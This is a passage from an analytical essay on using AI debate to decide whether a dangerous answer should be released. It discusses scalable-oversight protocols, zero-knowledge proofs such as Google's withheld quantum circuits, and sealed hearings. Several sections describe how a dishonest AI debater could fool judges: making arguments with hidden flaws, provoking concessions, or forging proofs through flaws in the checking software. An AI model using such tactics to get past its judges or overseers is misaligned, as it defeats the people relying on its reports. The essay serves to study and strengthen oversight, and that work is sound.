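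### Threatening to disclose

If an opponent could have objected to a claim but didn't, that is some evidence for the claim. Irving and colleagues designed a game that uses this. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it before a judge who cannot see it. Each may reveal only one pixel during the game. If Alice lies when she says a pixel is green, Bob can reveal it and win. If he leaves it hidden, he concedes that it is green.

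Bob can still dispute what the green means. If Alice says it is the cat's eye, he may say it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green above or below that spot, and they argue until they disagree about the colour of one pixel. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it extremely hard to lie to anyone who knew how to play, but they left formal experiments for later.

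In the lock debate, the debater against release might claim that the table on page 31 gives the same measurement for every cylinder. Only the debaters have the table. If the claim is false, the debater for release can show the judge two rows that differ. Those rows wouldn't help a burglar, because they show that the cylinders have no common flaw. If the claim is true, the debater for release has no differing rows to show, and the table stays hidden. The judge learns what sort of flaw the locks have, roughly the fourth of the five levels of disclosure, but not the measurement a toolmaker would need.

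This works so well because only a false claim leads to disclosure. The risk is greater when the dangerous detail is the proof of a true claim. If the debater for release says that no cheap tool can open the locks, its opponent can refute this only by producing one. But if the debater for release knows the tool works and expects its opponent to produce it, it gains nothing by denying that the tool exists, so it concedes the point and nobody has to see the tool.

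It helps here that the debater against release doesn't care about the people with vulnerable locks, because its opponent knows it will produce the tool if that wins the debate. A more scrupulous debater would make a weaker threat. A rule against ever showing working details would also weaken the threat, because the debater for release could then deny every danger without fear of contradiction.

Threats also fail when the debaters honestly disagree. If neither knows whether the tool would jam, neither has a reason to concede, and someone has to try the tool.

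A debater that is about to lose may gamble by forcing a disclosure. Irving and colleagues note that a Go player who is behind will often start a large fight, since a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one. The debater for release may likewise deny that the tool exists, in the hope that the demonstration goes wrong. They suggest giving the debaters graded scores between −1 and 1, with one debater's gain equal to the other's loss. For example, the debater for release could score −½ for conceding, −1 for forcing a demonstration that succeeds and 1 for forcing one that fails. If the demonstration fails with probability *p*, forcing it scores 2*p* − 1 on average, which is better than conceding only when *p* is above 25%. If conceding also scored −1, forcing a demonstration would be worthwhile at any chance of failure.

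These scores also have a drawback. The debater against release now earns 1 from a successful demonstration but only ½ from a concession, so it will try to provoke its opponent, perhaps by making a true claim sound like a bluff.

Sometimes neither side can settle the question within the limits on disclosure. Irving and colleagues would reward a debater that says so and can justify the claim. In their example, a player says that a game will last longer than 100 moves and proves it by holding out for 100 moves. In a release hearing, organisers would presumably withhold an answer whose safety remained undecided, which gives the debater against release a reason to keep the question unresolved even when it has no case.

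### Reducing the number of human judgements

Theorists have also tried to limit how many questions people must answer in a debate. They wanted to save time and money during training, but the same limits might reduce what people learn in a hearing.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) dropped the assumption that an honest debater has unlimited computing power. If a problem takes *T* steps to solve, the honest debater needs time proportional to *T* log *T*, and it can still beat a dishonest opponent with unlimited power. In the simplest version, one debater writes out all its working, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The number of human judgements is constant, however long the working is.

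When people's judgements vary, the number of samples of human opinion needed grows with *K*², where *K* measures how far a small shift in opinion can move the final result. Even a constant number can be large. With *K* = 1, the published protocol's figures give about 20 million samples on the disputed step. Nobody would hold a hearing that large, and a more careful proof could surely reduce the number, but each sample might mean another person reading the most sensitive line in the case.

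The record of a debate is also long, even if the judge reads little of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that the debater must write out the full argument in a form that people could check. A programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. In the lock hearing, the judge might read only one line, but the transcript would contain the whole attack.

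Debaters can avoid writing everything down by breaking the question into smaller claims and expanding only one at each stage. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe this as following a single branch, with people judging only the last sub-problem. A dishonest debater can exploit this method by making an argument whose flaw nobody can locate.

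The standard example is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that the number has factors, but no known method finds them quickly. Alice claims that it has none. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that each range contains no factors. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so he will probably challenge a true one and lose.

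In prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw, only to give each of Alice's claims a probability of being true. Alice must then say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low, which she can't do reliably if she doesn't know where the flaw is either. A human judges only in the last round.

The theorem bounds how much computing Bob needs compared with Alice, and how much Alice can win on average, over many questions, by giving wrong answers. Bob's relative computing needs grow by a factor of 2³*ᵠ* if Alice divides each claim into *q* parts. That factor is about a billion for ten parts, so she can use only a few. An honest Alice can count on winning only if small changes in the probabilities don't overturn her argument. The first version of the theorem defined this condition wrongly, and a July 2026 version corrects it.

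Average accuracy is good enough for training, where occasional errors do little damage. Buhl and colleagues likewise assume a setting where a few bad decisions can cause only a little harm. A hearing on a dangerous answer needs more than average accuracy, because a single mistaken release may be irreversible.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a guarantee for each individual question. Its example is a claim that holds if most published papers support it. Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts must not support it, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her by checking one of them at random. But if she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single miscounted paper would overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Bob may therefore object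 that her argument is too fragile, and if he is right, she loses.

The number *ρ* measures this fragility. It is 4 when Alice relies on two thirds of the papers. If the debaters divide the question *d* times and the fragility is at most *ρ* at each stage, one run of the debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρᵈ*. About *ρᵈ* log *n* runs will almost certainly expose it, where *n* is the length of the question, and each run requires one human judgement at the end. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can succeed with substantially fewer than *ρᵈ* judgements when the best available argument is this fragile at every stage. The proof assumes that the protocol can only obtain people's judgements and has no model of how they reach them.

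Partial disclosure can greatly reduce how much a judge needs to see. If the debaters divide each claim into 99 others at each of three levels, the bottom level has 970,299 claims. With *ρ* = 4, about 293 runs give a 99% chance of exposing a false answer.

### What a single question can give away

All these bounds are on the number of questions, and one question can contain the entire hazard. In slides for *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras present an imaginary debate in which one AI system claims that it can reverse the one-way function that protects Bitcoin. The other says this is a lie. They argue about an invented technique until the first system attaches its code, which the judge can run. The code fails, so the first system loses. If the code had worked, the evidence that settled the debate would have been a working attack on Bitcoin.

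Applying the theory of Li and colleagues to a release hearing, which they did not do, makes the problem sharper. If the debater against release lists 99 possible misuses of an answer and says that exactly one works, its case depends entirely on that one. *ρ* is therefore 1, the lowest possible value, and the protocol goes straight to that misuse. No claim could take fewer human judgements to check, but the only question the judge gets is about the misuse said to work, the burglar's tool.

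A debater for release who argues that all 99 misuses fail is in the opposite position. One mistake would overturn the whole argument, so *ρ* is 99, and with a limit of 4 this debater would lose at once. The organisers could raise the limit, but then Bob would have to pick misuses at random about 450 times to have a 99% chance of finding the one that works, and the judge would have examined nearly every misuse on the list by then. An opponent who already knew which misuse worked could avoid this search, but would have to point it out to the judge.

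Without an opponent, nobody would steer the judge towards the sensitive part, but the judge might still have to see it. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes protocols in which a single AI system proves its claim to a checker who makes spot checks. If the result would stay the same even with a fraction *ε* of the human answers wrong, the paper's most efficient protocol for this case needs a number of checks proportional to 1/*ε*. The paper also cites a proof that this cannot work for every problem. When the result depends on every answer being right, the checker has to check them all.

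Spot checks would therefore suit some parts of an argument that an answer is dangerous better than others. The number of vulnerable locks is added up from many sales records, so missing a few wrong records would hardly change it. But the claim that the tool opens the lock may depend on a single measurement, which a spot check could miss.

Debate directs the judge's attention to whatever the two sides dispute. Irving and colleagues say that it compresses the tree of possible arguments into "a single line of most contentious points". The most contentious point is not always the most dangerous one. If both debaters accept that the tool works and disagree about how many locks it opens, the judge can decide from sales records and never see the tool. But if they disagree about whether it jams, they will go directly to arguing about its mechanism.

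Organisers could use this by setting the order of topics, starting with how many locks are at risk and what replacing them would cost. If the numbers were trivial, the hearing could end before anybody described the tool. But if the danger is real, a debater for release who has nothing else left to dispute will still want to argue about the tool.

### Splitting the case among several judges

If no judge can safely hear the whole case, several judges could each hear a part. In the lock case, a locksmith could test whether the tool opens a sample cylinder, an engineer could measure whether other cylinders share the flaw, and an accountant could count how many are in use. The organisers would then combine the judges' findings. No experiment seems to have tested such a panel on a dangerous answer, so the following figures are only illustrations.

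Suppose a single judge who hears the whole case has a 5% chance of leaking it. If the case is split among three judges, each with the same independent chance of leaking their part, all three would leak in only one case out of 8,000. That means a much lower risk if a burglar needs all three parts. But the chance that at least one judge leaks is about 14%, so if any one part is dangerous on its own, splitting the case nearly triples the risk.

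The locksmith's part is clearly dangerous on its own. The organisers could file the maker's name off the cylinder, but a good locksmith would probably recognise it anyway. Splitting is more promising when the danger lies in data, such as a long list of measurements that are useless separately. It offers little protection against an idea hazard, because one sentence may be enough to convey the idea.

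Splitting also makes mistakes harder to correct, because judges who have each seen only one part cannot ask whether a doubtful part matters, as a panel that has seen the whole case can. If each judge is right 90% of the time and the organisers withhold an answer only when all three confirm their parts, they will stop just 73% of the real dangers and block 8% of the answers for which exactly one part of the alarm is false. If two confirmations are enough, they will stop 97% of the real dangers but block 83% of those answers.

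The judges could talk to one another, but then they would share the parts that the organisers had separated. Carro and colleagues compared discussion with voting, using judges who had all read the same debate. Human groups were most accurate with weighted voting, which doesn't require people to tell one another anything. When panels of similar judges discussed their answers, outnumbered judges abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. More varied panels showed the opposite pattern. A locksmith who is the only one to have seen the tool work will always be outnumbered, and can persuade the others only by describing what happened.

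The parts must also fit together, so someone has to confirm that the cylinder on the locksmith's bench is the same make as those in the accountant's records. Otherwise a dishonest debater could show the locksmith a weak lock that hardly anyone owns and show the accountant sales records for a strong one. The person who checks this may need to see most of the case.

### Fragments from many hearings

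Even if each debate reveals very little, the information might add up over several debates. Researchers who run debates already guard against this to protect their results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* did not let anyone judge two questions about the same story, because quotations from one debate might have given away the answer in another. Carro and colleagues let each participant judge only one debate.

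Fragments revealed in separate hearings might add up quickly. If every hearing on the same answer revealed a random 3.5% of it, the share revealed in the story debates, twenty hearings would reveal about half of the answer and sixty-five about 90%. Real debates would reveal less of the answer, because different debaters would probably return to the same disputed passages, but those passages are the most likely to matter.

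It is less clear how much people can infer from a fragment about the parts they haven't seen. Carro and colleagues had some judges read a debate on one aspect of a technology and then answer a question about another aspect. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be chance. But these judges were members of the public reading about unfamiliar subjects, and an expert collecting fragments on purpose would do better.

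Someone might learn a good deal from the verdicts alone. Suppose the lock factory has forty machines, and a burglar posing as a consultant asks the oracle about faults from the first twenty, then about faults from the other twenty. The organisers release one answer and withhold the other, so he learns which half contains the dangerous machine. He keeps halving the group, as Bob did with the ranges of prime numbers, and finds the machine after six rounds. He can do this without seeing a transcript, even if every hearing reaches the right verdict.

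To prevent this, judges would have to consider what earlier hearings had already revealed, including through the pattern of refusals. An official could keep a register of every disclosure and refuse an answer once the total became too large. But the register would hold in one place all the fragments that separate hearings had kept apart.

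## Proving that a danger exists without showing it

Partial disclosure still gives somebody a piece of the dangerous material, and the pieces can add up. A zero-knowledge proof is meant to give away none of it. A debater could use one to convince a judge that a burglar's tool works without revealing any part of the tool. The best available test of the idea is what happened after Google used such a proof to announce a dangerous discovery in March 2026.

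### A proof about a secret number

Two parties take part in a zero-knowledge proof. The prover claims to know something, and the checker wants evidence. The proof needs three properties:

- Completeness: a prover whose claim is true can convince the checker.
- Soundness: a prover whose claim is false will almost certainly fail.
- Zero knowledge: the checker learns only that the claim is true.

A small example has all three. Take the powers of 2 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. The seventh power of 2 is 128, which leaves 13. The prover says that she knows a power of 2 that leaves 13, but she doesn't want to reveal that it is the seventh. The remainders repeat after every eleven powers, so she can add exponents as if on an eleven-hour clock, where 5 + 7 makes 1. She and the checker then play several rounds, each with a fresh random number:

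1. The prover secretly picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 5. She works out that 2⁵ leaves 9 and sends the checker the 9.
2. The checker tosses a coin.
3. If it lands heads, she reveals the 5, and the checker confirms that 2⁵ leaves 9.
4. If it lands tails, she reveals only the sum of 5 and her secret, which is 1 on the clock. The checker multiplies 9 by 13 to get 117, which leaves 2, and confirms that 2¹ also leaves 2.

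A prover who knows the secret passes every time. A bluffer can prepare for heads or tails but not both, because anyone who had both answers could subtract 5 from 1 on the clock and get the secret, 7. She therefore has at most an even chance of passing each round, and less than one chance in a million of passing all twenty.

The checker sees either the random number or its sum with the secret, never both. He could have written the record of the game himself by choosing how the coin would land and then working backwards to a first message that fits. So he learns nothing about the 7 from the record, and he can't use it to convince anyone else, since he might have made it up.

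With numbers this small, anyone can find the 7 by trying all eleven possibilities, but real systems use numbers about 77 digits long. To publish a proof that everyone can check, cryptographers replace the coin with a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash unpredictably, so the prover can't easily control the result.

The same can be done with computer programs. In the blog post *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, the security company Trail of Bits describes a program that adds two hidden numbers and publishes the total, 5. The checker can be sure that the program ran correctly but can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. A more elaborate program could take an attack as its hidden input and publish the fact that the attack works.

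### What the debater against release would have to prove

Security analysts face a dilemma much like the one in a release hearing. An analyst who finds a flaw in important software can tell everyone, which endangers the users, or tell only the maker, who may ignore it. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes this dilemma and presents a tool that turns a flaw in real software into a zero-knowledge proof, so that the analyst can show that the flaw exists without showing how to exploit it.

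In the lock hearing, the debater against release would be the prover and the judge the checker. The hidden input would be the design of the burglar's tool, and a program would simulate the lock and report whether the tool opened it. This would fix the main weakness of stopping at level 3, where the debater gives no method, because a dishonest debater can make up a cheap tool but can't prove that it works.

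A proof that the tool works doesn't prove that the answer is dangerous. A capable debater might have invented the tool without page 31, in which case withholding the answer would protect nobody. The debater would have to show that the answer gives a burglar most of what is needed to build the tool. To do this, the debater could make the oracle's answer a second hidden input and prove that a short list of instructions turns the answer into the tool, though nobody seems to have tried this. The list would have to be much shorter than the tool's own design, or the debater could copy the design into it.

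The judge also has to see the checking program, which can reveal what the proof is meant to hide. If the program simulates the irregularity in every cylinder, anyone who reads it learns where the flaw is.

The debater for release can rarely use the same technique, because its proof would have to rule out every possible misuse.

### Google's withheld circuits

Bitcoin protects its users' money with elliptic-curve cryptography, a harder version of the puzzle about powers of 2. It uses a special rule to add together many copies of a fixed point on a curve. The number of copies is the owner's private key, and the resulting point is the public key. No known method lets an ordinary computer work back from the public key to the private one. A large enough quantum computer could do it with Shor's algorithm, and its operator could then spend the owner's money.

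No quantum computer can run the attack yet. It takes more than a thousand logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory. In *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, Bischoff put the record in July 2026 at just under 100. But researchers keep finding versions of the attack that need fewer resources. They measure those resources mainly in logical qubits and Toffoli gates, the resource-intensive elementary operations that largely determine how long the attack takes.

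On 31 March 2026, in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) announced that Google Quantum AI had found a more efficient quantum attack on elliptic curve cryptography. It would run in minutes on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate. The full paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), gives two versions. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. The team withheld the circuits, which are the detailed instructions for the quantum computer, and published a zero-knowledge proof that it had them.

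The proof covers only one part of the attack, the addition of two points on secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin uses. For the version that saves qubits, the exact claim is that the team possesses a circuit, which the published hash identifies, that adds points correctly on all 9,024 test inputs derived from that hash and uses at most:

- 1,175 logical qubits;
- 2,700,000 Toffoli and similar gates;
- 17,000,000 operations in total.

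The claim for the other version allows 1,425 qubits, 2,100,000 gates and the same number of operations.

The whole attack needs 28 of these additions. Each also needs three table lookups at 65,536 gates apiece, so the first version comes to 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608), or about 81 million gates, which is within the announced 90 million. The proof doesn't cover this last step, which relies on methods other researchers had already published.

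To avoid suspicion that it had chosen easy test inputs, the team derived them from the circuit. A circuit that failed on more than 1% of inputs would have at most a 0.99⁹⁰²⁴ chance of passing all 9,024 tests, which is less than one in 2¹³⁰. Shor's algorithm tolerates a few errors, so the circuit doesn't need to be perfect.

Smaller error rates are easier to hide. A prover working alone can make a harmless change to the circuit, which produces new test inputs, and try again until the circuit passes. If a circuit fails on 0.1% of inputs, this takes about 8,300 attempts on average. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender et al., 2026) reports that entrants in a public contest with the same kind of test searched for favourable inputs this way. A debater could do the same, so it would be safer for the judge to pick the inputs after the debater has committed to a design.

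Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that their claim reveals that the circuits carry out ordinary reversible arithmetic and process the key in blocks instead of one bit at a time. Neither feature would have surprised an expert, because other recent attacks had both.

### A forged proof

In April Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits produced a proof that seemed to beat Google's. Google's software accepted it as evidence of a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates, which is absurd. Mistakes in the program that examined the hidden circuit let it miss gates when counting and accept steps that no quantum computer can perform. The underlying cryptography had not failed. Google corrected the program, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

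A zero-knowledge proof still requires trust. Trail of Bits points out that people who once relied on scientific experts must now rely on programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. Google's mistakes were not unusual. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 previously unknown flaws in systems of the kind Google used. The systems' makers have since repaired all of them.

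Such flaws matter more when the prover is an AI system that wins by convincing the judge. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes an AI auditor that found a serious flaw of this kind in a software library. The flaw would have let a dishonest prover forge results in any program that relied on the faulty part. A debater with no real danger to report could look for a similar flaw instead.

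Ryan found Google's mistakes only because Google had published the program with good documentation. A closed hearing would benefit from using a checking program that many outsiders have already tried to break.

### How the secret came out

On 1 June, Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published two complete circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). One adds points with 1,192 qubits and 2.4 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses 1,446 qubits and 1.9 million Toffoli gates. Each needs slightly more qubits than Google's equivalent and roughly a tenth fewer gates.

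The key idea came from an earlier paper by members of the Google team about a different quantum algorithm. The most demanding part of adding two points is a multiplication or division, which circuits usually carry out with a version of Euclid's algorithm. Older designs updated two pairs of numbers at every step. The more efficient method first runs the algorithm on one pair, keeping a compact record of the choice made at each step, then replays the record on the other pair. This saves memory and avoids several separate multiplications.

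Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the improvement, congratulated Schrottenloher the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he admits that the team had not expected the secret to last the year. Quantum circuits share basic parts, so hiding a better way to add points would also have meant hiding the better way to multiply, which the team had already published. Bischoff writes that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days. But the forged proof in April revealed nothing about Google's circuits, and it took two months for anyone to publish a match.

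Gidney thinks that such secrets would be short-lived even without a revealing earlier paper. Announcing a solution and refusing to share it attracts attention, and quantum computing is such a small field that publicity could increase the number of people working on a problem a hundredfold. A problem is also easier to solve once people know that it has a solution. The mathematician George Dantzig solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. A public proof also reveals who knows the secret, and so whom to threaten or beat for it. Gidney concludes that the benefits are negligible and that "we should just publish openly."

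The publicity around Google's paper prompted a public contest to design a more efficient circuit for adding points, which more than 100 people and their AI agents entered. By 26 July they had brought the product of qubits and gates down to 1.50 billion, compared with 2.99 billion for Google's better circuit. The contest task was somewhat easier than Google's, but Long and colleagues adapted the winning circuit for the full attack, and at 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates it still used fewer qubits and gates than Google's. In November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cited an estimate of about 1,450 qubits and 40 million gates for the whole attack, compared with Google's 70 million gates for the same number of qubits.

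The contest followed Google's published method of testing circuits. Unfortunately, if a program can confirm a danger, an AI agent can use the same program to try thousands of variations and see at once which of them work.

A secret can also come out quickly when nobody has published a zero-knowledge proof. On 16 October 2017 researchers announced that millions of encryption keys made with software from the chipmaker Infineon were weak, but gave only limited details of the attack. By 5 November Bernstein and Lange had rebuilt the attack (*Reconstructing ROCA*, 2017). According to SecurityWeek, their version was 5 to 25% faster than the original.

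### Google's reasons for withholding

Babbush and colleagues had argued that quantum attacks were becoming practical enough for detailed instructions to help criminals and hostile states. When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they usually give the maker time to repair it before they publish. Replacing a currency's cryptography takes far longer than repairing a program, and some of the money may never be moved to safety. Over 1.7 million bitcoins are secured by an old type of lock, and many of their owners have probably lost the keys.

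They also thought that complete silence would be dangerous, because people who overestimate how hard an attack is will put off defending against it. But an unproven claim that Bitcoin was easier to break could have caused a panic, which would damage a currency that depends on public confidence. The zero-knowledge proof was meant to make the warning believable without showing attackers what to do. Babbush and Neven consulted the US government and urged other research teams to follow the same practice.

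In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson says he doubted from the start that this would help much, since other groups might soon find a smaller circuit once they knew that one existed. It reminded him of the physicists Frisch and Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium-235 a chain reaction needs and kept the result to themselves. The security experts he most respected rejected the comparison and told him that decades of experience favoured publication.

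His prediction came true, but that doesn't show that withholding is always pointless. Nobody could have run Google's attack in 2026, so two months of secrecy made little practical difference. A burglar, by contrast, can use a new tool the same evening, and two months might give the lock company enough time to warn its customers and protect the most valuable buildings. Google's circuits were also unusually easy to rebuild because the main idea had already been published.

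### Hiding the method but announcing that it exists

A zero-knowledge proof reveals that a method exists but hides the method itself. This protects well against a data hazard, such as the exact dimensions of the burglar's tool, because a burglar can't work out the dimensions just from knowing that they exist.

Such a proof does much less against an idea hazard. In 1938, a proof that a fission bomb was possible would have been as dangerous as the oracle's "yes". The proof also can't prevent an attention hazard, because it has to identify what is vulnerable. If burglars hear of a proof that a cheap tool opens one make of lock, they know which make to buy and take apart.

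A more precise claim is more useful to both the judge and the burglar. "A tool exists" might mean a machine the size of a car. "A tool that costs less than a pair of shoes and opens the door in ten seconds" lets the judge assess the risk, but burglars also learn that the tool is worth looking for. People planning their defences could use Google's figures for qubits and gates to estimate how much time they might have, but the figures also gave everyone in the contest a score to beat.

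### Dangers that a program can check

The technique also works only for dangers that a program can check. These include attacks on cryptography, which AI systems are already finding. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes new attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Programs can also check thefts from blockchains. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) explains how someone could prove that a sequence of transactions would drain an account without revealing the transactions. In both cases the target is mathematics or software, so a program can test the attack almost exactly as it would happen.

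The way zero-knowledge proofs work suggests that they can't establish most biological, social or political dangers, because no program can check for them. Nobody seems to have tried. Researchers had to infect mice to learn that the modified mousepox virus could kill vaccinated mice. No program could have confirmed this from the virus's genetic sequence. A program that could do so would itself be a hazard, because anyone could use it to search for worse viruses. If a debater claims that an answer would help a dictator rig an election, a program has even less to check, because the outcome depends on how millions of people behave.

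The lock falls in between. A program can check whether the tool opens a simulated cylinder, so a proof could settle that point. The judge would still have to assess from ordinary evidence whether the simulation matches the cylinders in people's doors.

So how much a judge should infer from a debater's failure to offer a proof depends on how often real dangers of that kind can be proved. Suppose that an answer has a 20% chance of being dangerous and that nobody can forge a proof. If the debater could prove 90% of real dangers of that kind, as might be true of attacks on software, its failure to do so lowers the chance to about 2.4%. With the illustrative figures used earlier, that is low enough to release the answer. If the debater could prove only 10% of them, as might be true in biology, the chance falls only to about 18%, so the judge has learned little.

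### When only a closed panel sees the proof

Gidney's objections mostly concern public announcements. If only a small panel bound to secrecy sees the proof, there is no publicity to start a contest, and outside researchers don't find out that the problem has a solution. There is also little point in threatening the judges to get the method, since they never learn it.

Google needed a proof that anybody could check, so a leaked copy would be as convincing as the original. A panel could instead use the kind with coin tosses, whose record convinces nobody who wasn't there. A judge could still tell a burglar that a cheap tool exists, but would have no proof to sell.

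The rumour can still do harm. "There is a cheap tool for these locks" is easier to remember and repeat than forty pages of metalwork. But a burglar who hears it still has to invent the tool, so a leak should do less damage. If the damage were a tenth as large, with *K* at 40 instead of 400, the acceptable chance of a leak for an answer with a 20% chance of being dangerous would rise from 4% to 40%. The damage would fall by less for an idea hazard, where the rumour may be most of what a capable adversary needs.

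Even if the whole panel keeps quiet, a refusal reveals some of the information, as it did to the burglar who posed as a consultant.

To supply the hidden input, the debater must design a complete working tool, even though an outline might have persuaded the judge in an ordinary hearing. The proof hides the design from the panel, but the file remains on the debater's computer, where a thief could find it.

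## Sealed transcripts and closed hearings

A hearing leaves behind more records than the design file on the debater's computer. The organisers can seal the transcript by restricting it to a named group or by destroying it after the verdict. They can learn from judges, who have long sealed records to protect state secrets, though none of that experience involves AI debates.

### Where the transcript goes

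Suppose the judge in the lock hearing has heard about the burglar's tool and withheld the answer. Nobody seems to have traced where the record of such a debate would go, but judging by how companies usually run AI models, copies would end up in at least six places.

| Copy | Why people keep it | Effect of sealing or destroying the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Official transcript | To record the case | Sealing protects it if the named group is trustworthy. Destruction removes it. |
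| Judge's notes, or an AI judge's written reasoning | To reach and explain the verdict | None, unless the order covers notes too. |
| Server logs | To fix faults and catch misuse of the models | None, unless someone switched logging off beforehand. |
| Backups | To recover from a crash | They last until they expire, perhaps months later. |
| Audit file | To check the verdict later | Sealing still lets an auditor read it. Destruction rules out an audit. |
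| Training data | To improve later debaters and judges | Sealing prevents further training, but models keep what they have learned. |

Logs and backups are easy to forget because machines make them automatically. Holding the debate on computers with no network connection and no logging would be safer than hunting for these copies afterwards. But then the debaters couldn't check online whether the flaw in the locks is already public, which may be the most important fact in the case. If they did search, they would leave a description of the flaw in a search company's logs.

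Training data is harder to deal with. Debate began as a training method, so past debates are natural training material. If a debater wins by describing the burglar's tool, training on that win makes the debater's successor more likely to produce similar descriptions, even if the transcript is later deleted.

If the organisers left every hearing that ended in a refusal out of the training data, a new judge trained to imitate the verdicts would learn to release everything. Take 1,000 hearings with the earlier illustrative figures, where 10% of the answers are dangerous and the judge is right 90% of the time. The judge releases 810 safe answers and 10 dangerous ones, and withholds the other 180. The 820 transcripts left for training would all end in release. It would be better to train on invented flaws in invented locks, or on dangers that have been public for years, though a judge trained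 this way might do worse on new dangers.

### What a verdict reveals

Even if every copy stays sealed, the person who asked the question receives either an answer or a refusal. In the same 1,000 hearings, 90 of the 180 withheld answers are dangerous. Anyone who learns of a refusal can therefore raise their estimate of the probability that the answer is dangerous from 10% to 50% without seeing any of the argument.

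News that a hearing is taking place can reveal even more. Suppose that one in a thousand of the oracle's answers is dangerous, but that one in ten of the answers that reach a hearing is. Someone who learns of a hearing then knows that the answer is a hundred times as likely to be dangerous as the average answer. If the organisers held nine decoy hearings on harmless answers for every real one, the chance that any given hearing concerned a dangerous answer would fall from 10% to 1%. The decoys would require only more computing time and more patience from the judges.

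Refusals are harder to disguise without losing safe answers. A judge who raises more false alarms makes each refusal a somewhat weaker sign of danger. The cautious judge from the earlier example, who withholds 98% of dangerous answers and 20% of safe ones, would withhold 98 dangerous answers and 180 safe ones, so only 35% of refusals would involve dangerous answers. The organisers could also refuse some answers at random. But to bring that share down from 50% to 25% with the first judge, they would have to refuse 180 of the 810 safe answers the judge had cleared, losing more than a fifth of the benefit of holding hearings.

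Patterns across many verdicts can also reveal information. If the organisers refuse most questions about one company's locks and hardly any about its competitors', a burglar has reason to target that company's locks first. Sealing a transcript also doesn't erase what people remember, though vetting may make judges less likely to talk.

### Eleven secrets from 7,000 pages

The US government once had to argue in court that a long text was too dangerous to publish, and much of its sealed argument is now public. In June 1971 *The New York Times* began printing extracts from the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War with 47 volumes and about 7,000 pages. The department had made only fifteen copies, according to *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (Kobrick, 2019). Daniel Ellsberg, a former official with access to one, gave the newspaper most of the history.

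The government asked the courts to stop the *Times*, and soon *The Washington Post* as well, from publishing any more. It had to explain to the courts what was dangerous without revealing it to the public. Solicitor General Erwin Griswold, who represented the government before the Supreme Court, therefore filed one open brief and one sealed one.

Sims (1993), in *Triangulating the Boundaries of the Pentagon Papers*, quotes Griswold's account of how he prepared the sealed brief. He spent an afternoon with officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. He asked them to "tell me what are the worst", took longhand notes and ended up with a list of 11 items. Justice White asked whether the Court could ignore everything else if it disagreed with Griswold about those items. Griswold thought it very likely could,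 but admitted that he had not examined all the rest.

The first item covered four entire volumes on secret peace negotiations. The others concerned:

- possible offence to allies who were helping in the war;
- CIA agents still active in Southeast Asia;
- military plans of the SEATO alliance;
- an American estimate of how the Soviet Union would react to the war;
- a footnote on the weapons it could supply;
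- a discussion of using nuclear weapons if China attacked Thailand;
- a cable from the ambassador in Moscow;
- military talks between South Vietnam and Laos;
- the interception of enemy communications;
- negotiations over prisoners of war.

Several items gave a volume and page number. A Soviet intelligence officer with a copy of the history would have needed weeks to read its 2.5 million words, but with the brief he could have turned straight to the passages that most worried Washington. A debater creates the same attention hazard by pointing to page 31.

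The Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three on 30 June, four days after hearing the case. The secret brief stayed sealed for five years, until the Justice Department released it in July 1976 among 232 pages of sealed papers. The release followed a Freedom of Information Act request from the journalist Anthony Lewis, and hardly anyone noticed it. Officials had blacked out some passages. Sims obtained more of the sealed material in 1993 but had to sue for the rest. *The Secret Briefs and the Secret Evidence*, a later collection of the documents from the National Security Archive, notes that the brief still had deletions.

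### How the claims held up

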